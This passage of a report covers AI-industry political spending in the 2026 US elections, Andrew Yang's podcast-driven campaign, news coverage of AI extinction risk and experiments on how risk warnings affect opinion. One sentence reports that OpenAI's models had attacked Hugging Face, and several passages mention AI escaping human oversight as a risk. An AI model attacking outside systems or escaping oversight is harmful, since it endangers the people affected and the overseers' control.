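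A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to argue for stronger rules, led by two former congressmen, one from each party. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has given the non-profit $40 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that favours safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

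Estimates of how much Leading the Future has raised vary widely. In April 2026 the group claimed more than $140 million for its whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and Koltai gives $125 million. But Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies, counted $75.8 million across the network's three main super PACs in the middle of the year. Nearly all of that $75.8 million came from three households. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

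The smaller figure fits the other filings better. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, and its network had $34 million left in its last report before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Those sums total $86 million, which counts some money twice because most of the payments went to the group's own affiliates. The larger totals presumably include pledges, or gifts to an allied non-profit that doesn't disclose its donors.

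| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main organisation | Super PAC, which names its donors | Non-profit, which need not | Koltai |
| Total it claims to have raised | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) | Axios; Axios |
| Passed to its super PAC for Democrats | $20 million (Think Big) | $15.4 million (Jobs and Democracy) | Koltai |
| Passed to its super PAC for Republicans | $20 million (American Mission) | $7.9 million (Defending Our Values) | Koltai |

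Leading the Future discloses its donors, but not always who receives its money. The Campaign Legal Center has complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission sent more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, as reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). Public First is more open about who receives its money, but its super PACs' filings often name only the non-profit as the donor. Early press reports linked Public First to Moskovitz, but his representative told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were paying for it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argued that this secrecy weakened Public First's complaints about its opponents' candour. The criticism is fair, particularly because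 Public First wants AI companies to disclose more.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's donation on elections. The rule has limited effect, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and spend more of its other donations on campaigns. But it does mean nobody can trace a particular television advertisement to Anthropic.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

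Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the main sponsor there of the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. The act requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The bill's threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That is far short of human extinction, but the bill dealt with some of the same dangers because it covered AI that acts without meaningful human control. The legislature had also passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the bill's strongest provision, but the governor made its removal a condition of signing.

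When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. By the middle of 2026, its network had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Almost all of that money was spent against Bores.

The best-known advertisements attacked Bores not for his bill but for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, a damaging charge in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores had left the company years earlier and said he did so because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the donors to Leading the Future. Some of the material mentioned AI. Bores's campaign complained that Leading the Future accused him of secretly working for the AI industry and mailed glossy leaflets full of online jargon to people who had never heard the word "doomer".

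Super PACs spent $19.26 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Sledge puts the combined spending of the two big networks, Leading the Future and Public First, at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First's super PACs supplied about $13 million of the support and smaller groups supplied the rest. Bores's campaign had not planned to make AI safety its main theme, but the press wrote about little else because both sides spent so much.

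On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by 35.0% to 39.1%. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* calls the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman had chosen him, and a super PAC with money from Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Counting that money and the spending against Bores, the two sides were almost level, at about $18 million and $19 million. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and the lawyer George Conway also ran. Nobody can say which of these factors decided such a close race.

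It is also unclear what the industry gained. Lasher had co-sponsored the same safety bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), so Leading the Future had spent $8 million to replace the bill's author with a co-sponsor. It presumably meant to frighten other politicians, but the spending also energised the industry's opponents. A week after the vote, Public First Action announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and later founded an advocacy group to influence his party's policy.

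### Advertisements that left out AI

The Palantir attacks were typical in avoiding AI, the issue that had brought in the money. Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns by the two networks and found that they often did not mention AI. Think Big and American Mission both drew on Leading the Future's funds, but Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* lists immigration, Trump and health care as the usual themes.

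A campaign consultant would find it normal for these advertisements to discuss Trump instead of AI, since they are meant to win the seat and few people choose a congressman for his views on model testing. Leading the Future had a further reason to avoid the subject, because its position on regulation was unpopular. But a candidate who wins with this kind of help has no mandate on AI, because the voters were never asked about it. The candidate still knows who paid for the advertisements, and politicians could see them as a message about AI.

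This also limits what we can learn about existential risk from the spending. Public First's donors may well include people who fear extinction, but the group rarely used its advertisements to persuade others of that danger.

### The midterms, and whether money changes minds

After the Bores race, Leading the Future grew cautious. It reported no new donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and that the biggest network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and systems that might "maybe kill us all".

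By 26 June the industry's side had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections and the safety side nearly $28 million, Fortune (2026) reported. By 6 November the totals were $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the safety side, according to Gage, who includes populist groups hostile to the AI industry in the safety total. Both counts come from a tracker that the news site Transformer built from federal filings.

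The winners quickly claimed credit. Gage records that all 11 candidates whom two of the populist groups opposed were defeated. This is limited evidence of the groups' influence, because a group can choose targets who are already in trouble, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans anyway. It is also unclear how much voters cared about AI. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, whereas *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a survey in which under 0.5% named either as their most important issue. Exit poll respondents were asked about the subject directly, while survey respondents had to think of it themselves.

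Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that this kind of money buys policy. It counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, and says a super PAC can determine whether a new member supports a bill. This may be true, but the sums alone cannot establish it, because donors may give to politicians because they already agree with them. Bores wrote his bill before the safety groups spent any money on him, and the industry attacked him for a position he already held.

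Better evidence would be a politician who changed position after the money arrived while colleagues in a similar situation did not. Even that test would miss the most important kind of influence. If a member of Congress drops a safety bill because she remembers what happened to Bores, Leading the Future gets what it wanted without spending anything, and the influence won't appear in any filing. Colvin reported that such spending worried some local candidates, but a great many politicians still called for regulation that September.

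### Preparing for 2028

Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars left after the midterms, and a super PAC may keep what it has not spent. Transformer's December 2026 series on the next presidential election, which includes Stokel-Walker's guide to the candidates, has an article on an AI "money machine" that it says is "gearing up for a huge 2028 election". Another article covers the fight over the Democrats' AI policy, where the contenders include Bores's new group, Who Decides, and Tomorrow Together, one of the populist groups that claimed victories in November. Ten days after the midterms, a Democratic political group was starting to look for ways to meet voters' concerns about AI before the presidential election (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

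The companies are also approaching candidates directly. The day after the midterms, OpenAI's head of global affairs published an essay calling AI "the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election" and posing five questions for anyone thinking of running (Lehane, 2026, *Special Edition*). Anthropic had already begun hiring for a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates of both parties (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). The company wants every serious candidate to understand the technology "and the case for governing it well".

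This resembles the fellowships more than the super PACs, because Anthropic is offering knowledge. Candidates badly need it, and the company knows things about its own models that no independent expert does. But Horizon's critics worried about a foundation with ties to the laboratories, and here the adviser is itself a laboratory, which the next president may have to regulate.

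## How the message travelled: podcasts, social media and news coverage

Andrew Yang became nationally known with very little advertising. By early March 2019 he had spent about $33,000 on Facebook advertisements and nothing on television, according to The Daily Beast's *How Little Known Andrew Yang May End Up on the 2020 Debate* (2019). He reached people through long podcast interviews and the fans who shared them. Fans mostly shared his plan to pay every adult $1,000 a month, and his warning that AI might threaten humanity barely spread. In September 2026 a similar warning spread nationally within days, after an Anthropic researcher resigned to give it.

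### From Sam Harris to Joe Rogan

In June 2018 Yang appeared on *Making Sense*, the podcast of the author Sam Harris. In a January 2020 New York Times column, *Did I Just Get Yanged?*, Weiss quotes Yang as saying, "What launched us was Sam Harris." Yang said that a fan of Harris's got him an invitation to speak at the Wing Ding, a big Democratic fundraiser in Iowa. Harris also introduced Yang to Joe Rogan, a martial arts commentator with one of the most popular podcasts in the country.

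Yang first warned about AI on Reddit three months before the interview, so if Harris gave him the idea, he did so earlier, perhaps because Yang listened to his podcast.

Yang recorded Rogan's show on 12 February 2019, and they talked for almost two hours. A few days later Yang wrote to his supporters that the video already had nearly a million views on YouTube. A friend had joked that the campaign would have a "Before Rogan" phase and an "After Rogan" phase, and Yang thought the friend was probably right. By October the video had passed 4 million views. An aide told CNN (2019) that the aftermath was "absolute chaos" because the campaign was not ready for so many new supporters.

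On 2 April the campaign announced that it had raised $1.7 million in February and March, and Yang said that 95% of his total came after the Rogan interview, according to Business Insider's *Longshot 2020 presidential candidate Andrew Yang is using an online meme army* (2019). The number of donors rose tenfold in seven weeks.

| Date | Donors to the campaign | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 February 2019 | About 8,000 | The Daily Beast |
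| About 6 March | More than 47,000 | The Daily Beast |
| By 12 March | 65,000 | Axios |
| 2 April | 80,000 | Business Insider |
| Later that spring | More than 100,000 | Yang |

The $17.92 that Business Insider reported must be the average gift, although its wording suggests the average amount each donor gave. Dividing $1.7 million by 80,000 people gives about $21 each. An average gift of $17.92 implies roughly 95,000 gifts, so some people gave more than once.

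Yang's Twitter following also grew, from about 34,000 to about 287,000. It was just over 90,000 in early March, so most of the growth came after the first rush of donations.

Other media were also giving Yang attention. Time, CBS and Fox all ran stories about the campaign in the same week as the Rogan interview, and within days Tucker Carlson interviewed him on Fox News. Before the middle of March, he also recorded an interview for *The Breakfast Club*, a national hip-hop radio show. The totals don't show how much each interview contributed, and some journalists may have called because of Rogan. Still, CNN's reporter found that people at Yang's rallies usually said they had first heard of him from the Rogan interview. Early supporters called themselves "OG" (original gangster) members of the "Yang Gang" to distinguish themselves from people who had discovered him in the debates.

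### Small donors and the debate stage

This attention was unusually valuable because of the Democratic Party's donor threshold for its televised debates. A podcast listener who gave one dollar could help Yang qualify, and appearing on television would then bring him a larger audience and more donations. His campaign manager, Zach Graumann, was counting on this. He told The Daily Beast that if Yang could explain his basic income proposal "on the national stage", he could "light the country on fire".

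Yang's fans also understood the rule. Sandi Curry, a 62-year-old American living in Ecuador to stretch her Social Security payments, asked all her friends to give Yang $1 so they could hear him debate. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board popular with some of Donald Trump's most racist supporters, discussed how to persuade one another to donate too. Graumann said the campaign had been unaware of this and did not want donations motivated by hate.

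The pace of giving suggests that the target itself attracted donors. Yang gained about 1,800 donors a day between the Rogan interview and 6 March, then about 3,000 a day until he reached 65,000. Over the next three weeks he gained only about 700 a day. Some of this slowdown would have happened anyway as the excitement faded, but fans also had less reason to give once Yang had qualified.

The debates' effect on fundraising is harder to show. Yang raised a little under $1 million a month from February until the first debates at the end of June, and more than three times as much per month over the summer. That is what Graumann had predicted, but Elon Musk's endorsement and Yang's prize draw came in the same period, so the debates account for only part of the increase.

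The loop's weak point was that having many donors did not guarantee support in the polls. Once the party made its polling test compulsory, donors alone could not qualify a candidate, and Yang missed the January 2020 debate despite having far more donors than he needed.

### A case study of one interview

The fullest academic account of Yang's rise is *Power in Ideas* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), a short book by Adams and Kreiss on how ideas gain influence in politics. They thought researchers should read closely to understand what an idea means and use numbers to measure how far it spreads. They applied this method to Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay on reparations for slavery, Mark Zuckerberg's speech on free expression, and Yang's basic income, which he called the Freedom Dividend.

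The Yang study draws on his conversation with Rogan, an interview with a senior member of his communications staff, Google searches and campaign finance records. The news site Heavy quotes its findings at length. A chapter on basic income in Yang's 2018 book had attracted little interest. The study concluded that the Rogan interview, almost a year later, "powerfully encoded this idea into discourse". Searches for basic income rose steeply afterwards, and the campaign's donations doubled between 12 and 28 February. Between 2004 and the middle of 2020, the searches that Google most closely associated with "universal basic income" all included Yang's name.

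The staff member told Adams and Kreiss that the people Yang appealed to would happily listen for one and a half to two hours "if they have something interesting to say", much longer than a television debate would give him. They also thought it mattered that Rogan invited guests of every political persuasion, since an idea from his show could reach people who would never attend a Democratic rally.

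Adams and Kreiss make a good case, because several kinds of evidence agree and the increase followed so soon after the interview. The search data support a slightly narrower conclusion, that Americans came to connect basic income with Yang. By 2020 he had been in six debates and had talked about basic income in most of them, so a person searching for both may never have heard of the podcast. Adams and Kreiss also chose an interview they already knew had gone well. Comparing it with Rogan's interview of Tulsi Gabbard would have helped to show how much of the increase was due to Rogan and how much to Yang's offer of $1,000 a month.

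They studied basic income and did not set out to track Yang's warning about AI, although that warning was also public before the Rogan interview.

### What people passed on

In the spring of 2019 Yang sent supporters a list of the interviews, articles and videos they shared most, and asked them to send their favourites to friends. The long interviews were with Rogan, *The Breakfast Club*, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, *Freakonomics* and Harris. The press coverage came from the New York Times, CNBC, the Washington Post, Business Insider and CNN. The short videos included his campaign launch and a clip about paying the Freedom Dividend in New Hampshire.

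None of the titles on the list is about the dangers of AI. Yang might have mentioned them during the hours of conversation, most probably with Harris. In his letter about the Rogan interview, he named two topics, automation's effect on the economy and basic income. He also named policies that he thought had attracted supporters, including banning robocalls, paying college athletes and putting a psychologist in the White House. The letter does not mention AI or his proposed Department of Technology.

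The main profiles of Yang, in the Daily Beast, Business Insider and CNN, don't mention any warning of extinction. The Daily Beast wrote that he had built his campaign "almost exclusively" on the need for a basic income as machines took people's jobs. Business Insider credited him with raising an alarm about automation. CNN called the Freedom Dividend the dominant issue of his campaign, and its long report from his rallies described the crowd chanting about PowerPoint and the Spanish flu.

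Weiss gave Yang the best opportunity to raise superintelligence when she asked where the country would be in 50 years if nothing changed, and what the worst case was. He predicted "the collapse of the government in its current form", political break-up and "mass riots and violence". Those are terrible things, but a country can recover from them, and he expected inequality to cause them.

Yang rarely gave journalists the warning that they left out, so it would be unfair to blame them for the omission. He chose what to emphasise well before they did. Business Insider cites a Washington Post analysis in which 65% of his social media posts were about economic inequality, compared with 22% of Elizabeth Warren's and 19% of Bernie Sanders's. Yang said he was last among the candidates in press mentions that spring, so he had good reason to use the little coverage he got for his most popular idea.

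Basic income was also much easier to share. Joseph Anthony, a marketing executive, told Business Insider that Yang's message was simple and suited to memes. Fans posted Yang's face with the slogan "secure the bag", meaning the $1,000. A disabled veteran at Yang's New Year's Eve party told Weiss that he needed an oil change and had a leaking roof, expenses the money could have helped cover. A warning that machines may one day kill everyone offered people no such benefit and, in 2019, no obvious way to help.

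Yang gained a bigger audience, but it mostly learned about basic income. This should have worried donors who hoped that his audience would also learn about existential risk.

### What AI news covers

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number began to climb around 2016 and first peaked in 2019, the year of Yang's campaign. It then fell until ChatGPT sent it far higher in 2023. They also had trained coders read 208 articles from mid-2021 to mid-2022, and found that journalists wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures.

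*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best estimate of how often the press covers existential risk. The researchers collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select those that reported some harm from AI and summarise each harm. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

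Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of these articles, and in 6.7% of those from North America. The category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI and systems that act against human interests. About half of the articles mentioned harms to society such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal problems such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Of the six categories reported, only the environment, at 1.86%, received less attention than existential risk.

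The 7% is a share of only the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, so it makes the subject look more common than it was. The researchers had started with 42,853 articles containing words related to AI, and existential risk appeared in just under 3% of those. Both figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the harms into categories. When the researchers compared its sorting with their own, they judged that it had put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category, and they left out several categories that it handled badly.

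Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second study by the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos), looked separately at 7,893 articles from American outlets. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and mass harm, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Yet the politicians who demanded laws against existential risk in September 2026 were mostly Democrats.

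American news coverage of AI is often negative, but so is American coverage of other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the morals of 8,924 AI stories from 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American stories more often had cautionary morals, about risk, greed and bias. About 33% of them were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But an even higher share of North American stories on other subjects, 41%, were negative. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

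A news story can urge caution about AI without warning of extinction, as a story about a biased hiring program does. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that social and economic effects were the most common topics in generative AI coverage by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

### Whom journalists quote

Journalists rely heavily on the industry for comments on AI. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media measurement firm CARMA, examined 6,006 articles published by 500 leading outlets around the world between January and June 2026. Among the main groups of commentators, chief executives made up 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%. A 2018 study of British news, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, also found that a third of sources came from industry,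 almost twice as many as from universities.

The choice of source affects the tone of news coverage. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. Sanchis found that chief executives appeared in the most positive coverage. But respondents in a 19-country survey for the same report trusted academics most on AI and ranked chief executives among the least trusted. CARMA advises companies on publicity, so it has an interest in telling them that their message needs work, but the result is believable.

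In the first half of 2026, this coverage was moving away from existential risk. Sanchis reports that AI escaping human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but that cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons then overtook it.

Sanchis also ranked ten technology chief executives by their prominence in the coverage. Musk (30%), Sam Altman (28%) and Dario Amodei (17%) together accounted for three-quarters of the total. In September all three called for slower AI development within a few days of one another. Reporters already quoted them regularly, so they were much more likely to get into the papers than an academic with the same opinion.

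### Seven days in September 2026

The warnings began with Jacob Coxon's post on Tuesday 8 September about leaving Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked there for only four months and gave up his shares by leaving. Several people still at Anthropic supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

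Politicians responded almost at once. On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. By Friday morning dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had demanded urgent action.

Amodei published his essay on Saturday. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that "even an extra year or two" of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a sign the industry needed to slow down (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning"*, 2026). About an hour after the PBS article appeared, Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted more than Amodei was offering, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. On Monday evening, Trump attacked Amodei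 by name.

This order of events makes it likely that the warnings prompted the statements, and in some cases there is stronger evidence. The politicians who called for legislation within a day of Coxon's post were responding directly to it, and Senator Adam Schiff named Altman and Amodei as his reason for speaking. For comparison, most of the possible Democratic presidential candidates had avoided a question about pausing AI only weeks earlier.

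The timing makes other politicians' statements look more like a reaction than they were. Sanders had been demanding a halt since August and had announced a bill to ban superintelligence by Friday, so Amodei's essay on Saturday cannot have given him the idea. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wanted every AI system to have a "kill switch", was already one of his party's most active supporters of regulation. Coxon gave both men an audience for views they already held. Trump had a separate reason to speak that Monday, since he was due to receive President Xi Jinping at the White House on Thursday, as Edelson notes, and was eager to present America as the winner of the AI race. All of them were also speaking eight weeks before the midterm elections.

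No content analysis has yet measured the September coverage, so nobody knows what share of AI news was about extinction that month, or whether the share stayed high. The journalists covering it were uneasy. The public radio programme *On the Media* devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

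Others thought the press was helping the companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI in warfare while executives get very rich. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, had made a similar case in April. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by casting doubt on the harm their products did. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies delay it by exaggerating a future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology.

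Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated wording from a statement on extinction risk from AI that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. The repeated wording is much stronger evidence than timing because it shows where she got the phrase, but it doesn't show that the signatories were trying to distract her. Kayser-Bril suggests that the idea was new to governments in 2023, but Brad Sherman had raised it in Congress in 2000, and the White House had considered it and set it aside in 2016.

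The news studies are also evidence against the idea that extinction was crowding out other harms, at least until late 2024, when about seven times as many articles covered harms to society as covered extinction. Talk of extinction did not seem to distract Congress from data centres in September 2026 either, since the only AI bill that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to bring to the House floor the following week was about them.

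A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The Democrat still supported a new select committee on AI, because its staff could study the subject and "do that work for me".

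## Experiments and opinion polls: whether warnings about AI change minds

The House Democrat's claim that people like Jacob Coxon usually damage their own credibility was a guess about how audiences react to warnings of extinction, and researchers have tested parts of it. People who read about existential risk from AI become slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and there is little sign that they care less about ordinary harms. In polls, most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but few vote on the issue. Democrats have overtaken Republicans as the more worried party.

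### Emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021 Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the country, about 7,300 people. They sent each legislator one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet or, as the control, background on the think tank, and presented AI either as a contest for technological and economic leadership or as an ethical problem. Every email invited legislators to a webinar that December, and the Schiffs recorded who clicked on the links, registered and attended.

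*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with a control email, and that stories raised it by 34%. The Schiffs' later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives 30% for stories. The gap is small on either figure, and the Schiffs treat stories and expertise as equally effective. These percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean about 134 responding to a story.

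Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about competition among legislators of both parties. Legislators with plenty of staff engaged much more than those whose legislatures meet for only about a month a year. This is a problem for campaigners, because part-time legislators probably need the information most. Engagement was also higher in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI.

These were real politicians dealing with their ordinary email, so their behaviour is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. But a click shows curiosity, possibly an aide's, rather than agreement, and the Schiffs did not measure how anyone later voted. The stories they describe were also about things that had already happened, such as growing competition between America and China, or the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly detained because of facial recognition. A story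 about extinction cannot describe a real victim like him. The experiment therefore gives good reason to include a person's story in an email about AI, but it is a poor guide to how legislators would react to one of Brad Sherman's speeches.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from the harms AI already causes, as Kayser-Bril and other critics of the news coverage believe. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose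 them to fit the results.

Each experiment had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

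The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, roughly what would happen if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the groups at random, so they can be fairly confident that the headlines caused the change. The result was less certain on a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 could have been chance once they allowed for the 69 hypotheses they were testing.

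If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign that a result is not just chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
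|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
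| Impact if they happened | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes, in the May experiment, is a fall. It is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so someone who had seen only that experiment might reasonably have believed the critics. But the fall did not recur a month later. In February, the existential headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes AI as a whole seem more dangerous.

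In all four groups of the June experiment, people thought AI was less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than immediate harm, which is sensible. But they rated the two as about equally significant if they did happen, which is odd, since human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps they did not take the scenario literally, or a scale that stopped at ten left them no room to express the difference. If they did not take it literally, a politician who warns of human extinction may leave many listeners thinking only that AI could do something quite bad.

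The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading five headlines, but many of the critics are worried about governments. A review article, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a Senate committee that spends more of its hearing days on superintelligence has fewer for biased lending, even if every voter still cares about both.

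### Believing a warning and acting on it

People can accept that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes a test of different messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. It recommends that campaigners talk about employment, relationships and mental health, on the theory that this will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks.

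The test supports Andrew Yang's instinct to campaign on lost jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with September 2026, when a post about extinction got an immediate response from Congress. Politicians are not typical members of the public, and they react to what they think voters will want next. Coxon was also giving up shares in the company he was criticising, two months after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A warning in a survey comes with no comparable sacrifice or event. The test is probably a good guide to which message to print on a leaflet in a quiet month, but a much worse guide to what people will do after an alarming event.

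It is also doubtful that demand for protection from job losses would lead to laws that control dangerous AI systems. That demand may instead lead to retraining schemes, as when Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for affected workers, and these would do nothing to control such systems.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

In political science, an elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent person that people use to form their own opinions. Most voters can't judge an argument about AI alignment, so they might reasonably go by who is making it. A direct test would show four groups the same paragraph about extinction, attributed to a different source for each group (a Democratic senator, a Republican senator, a computer scientist or the head of an AI company), and ask whether they supported regulation.

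*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment similar to part of this test, on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Brodeur and his colleagues presented AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad, and varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The content affected support for regulation, but the messenger made hardly any difference.

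This doesn't necessarily apply to Trump or Dario Amodei, because scientists and journalists are outsiders to the industry who aren't asking for votes or selling an AI system. A chief executive's warning could be more persuasive than a scientist's because he seems to be speaking against his own interest, or less persuasive because people suspect him of advertising. Both reactions were common in September 2026, but we can't tell from that month's events which was stronger, since executives, researchers and politicians all spoke within days of one another and most people heard them together.

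*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered with dates from 21 August to 1 November 2026, asks participants what they expect from AI, prompts some of them to think about their economic identity, and then has everyone divide $100 among four organisations that deal with AI's social and economic consequences. It could show whether people judge AI differently when they think of themselves as workers, but it would not show whether Republicans change their minds when a Republican president tells them to.

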